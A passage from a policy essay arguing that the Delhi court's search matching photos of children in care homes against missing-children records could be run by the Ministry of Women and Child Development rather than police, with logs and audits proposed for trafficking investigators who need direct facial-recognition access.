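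The infrastructure argument is persuasive about live scanning, because the cameras do the same thing whoever is on the list. It is much less persuasive about the search the Delhi court wanted, which compared photos of children in children's homes with photos of missing children. That search needed no street cameras or criminal database. The Ministry of Women and Child Development already held the records of missing children, so it could have run the comparison itself and sent likely matches to the police to confirm, without the police owning the software.

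This kind of separation is harder to undo than a promise to use a system for only one purpose, since a police force that wanted to scan a rally would first have to obtain a system and explain why. It would not suit every investigation. Trafficking detectives need to search advertisements quickly and may need to repeat a search as new leads come in, so sending each request to another agency could cause delays that put a child at risk. A law covering these detectives would have to rely on logs, an outside auditor and penalties for searches unrelated to trafficking.
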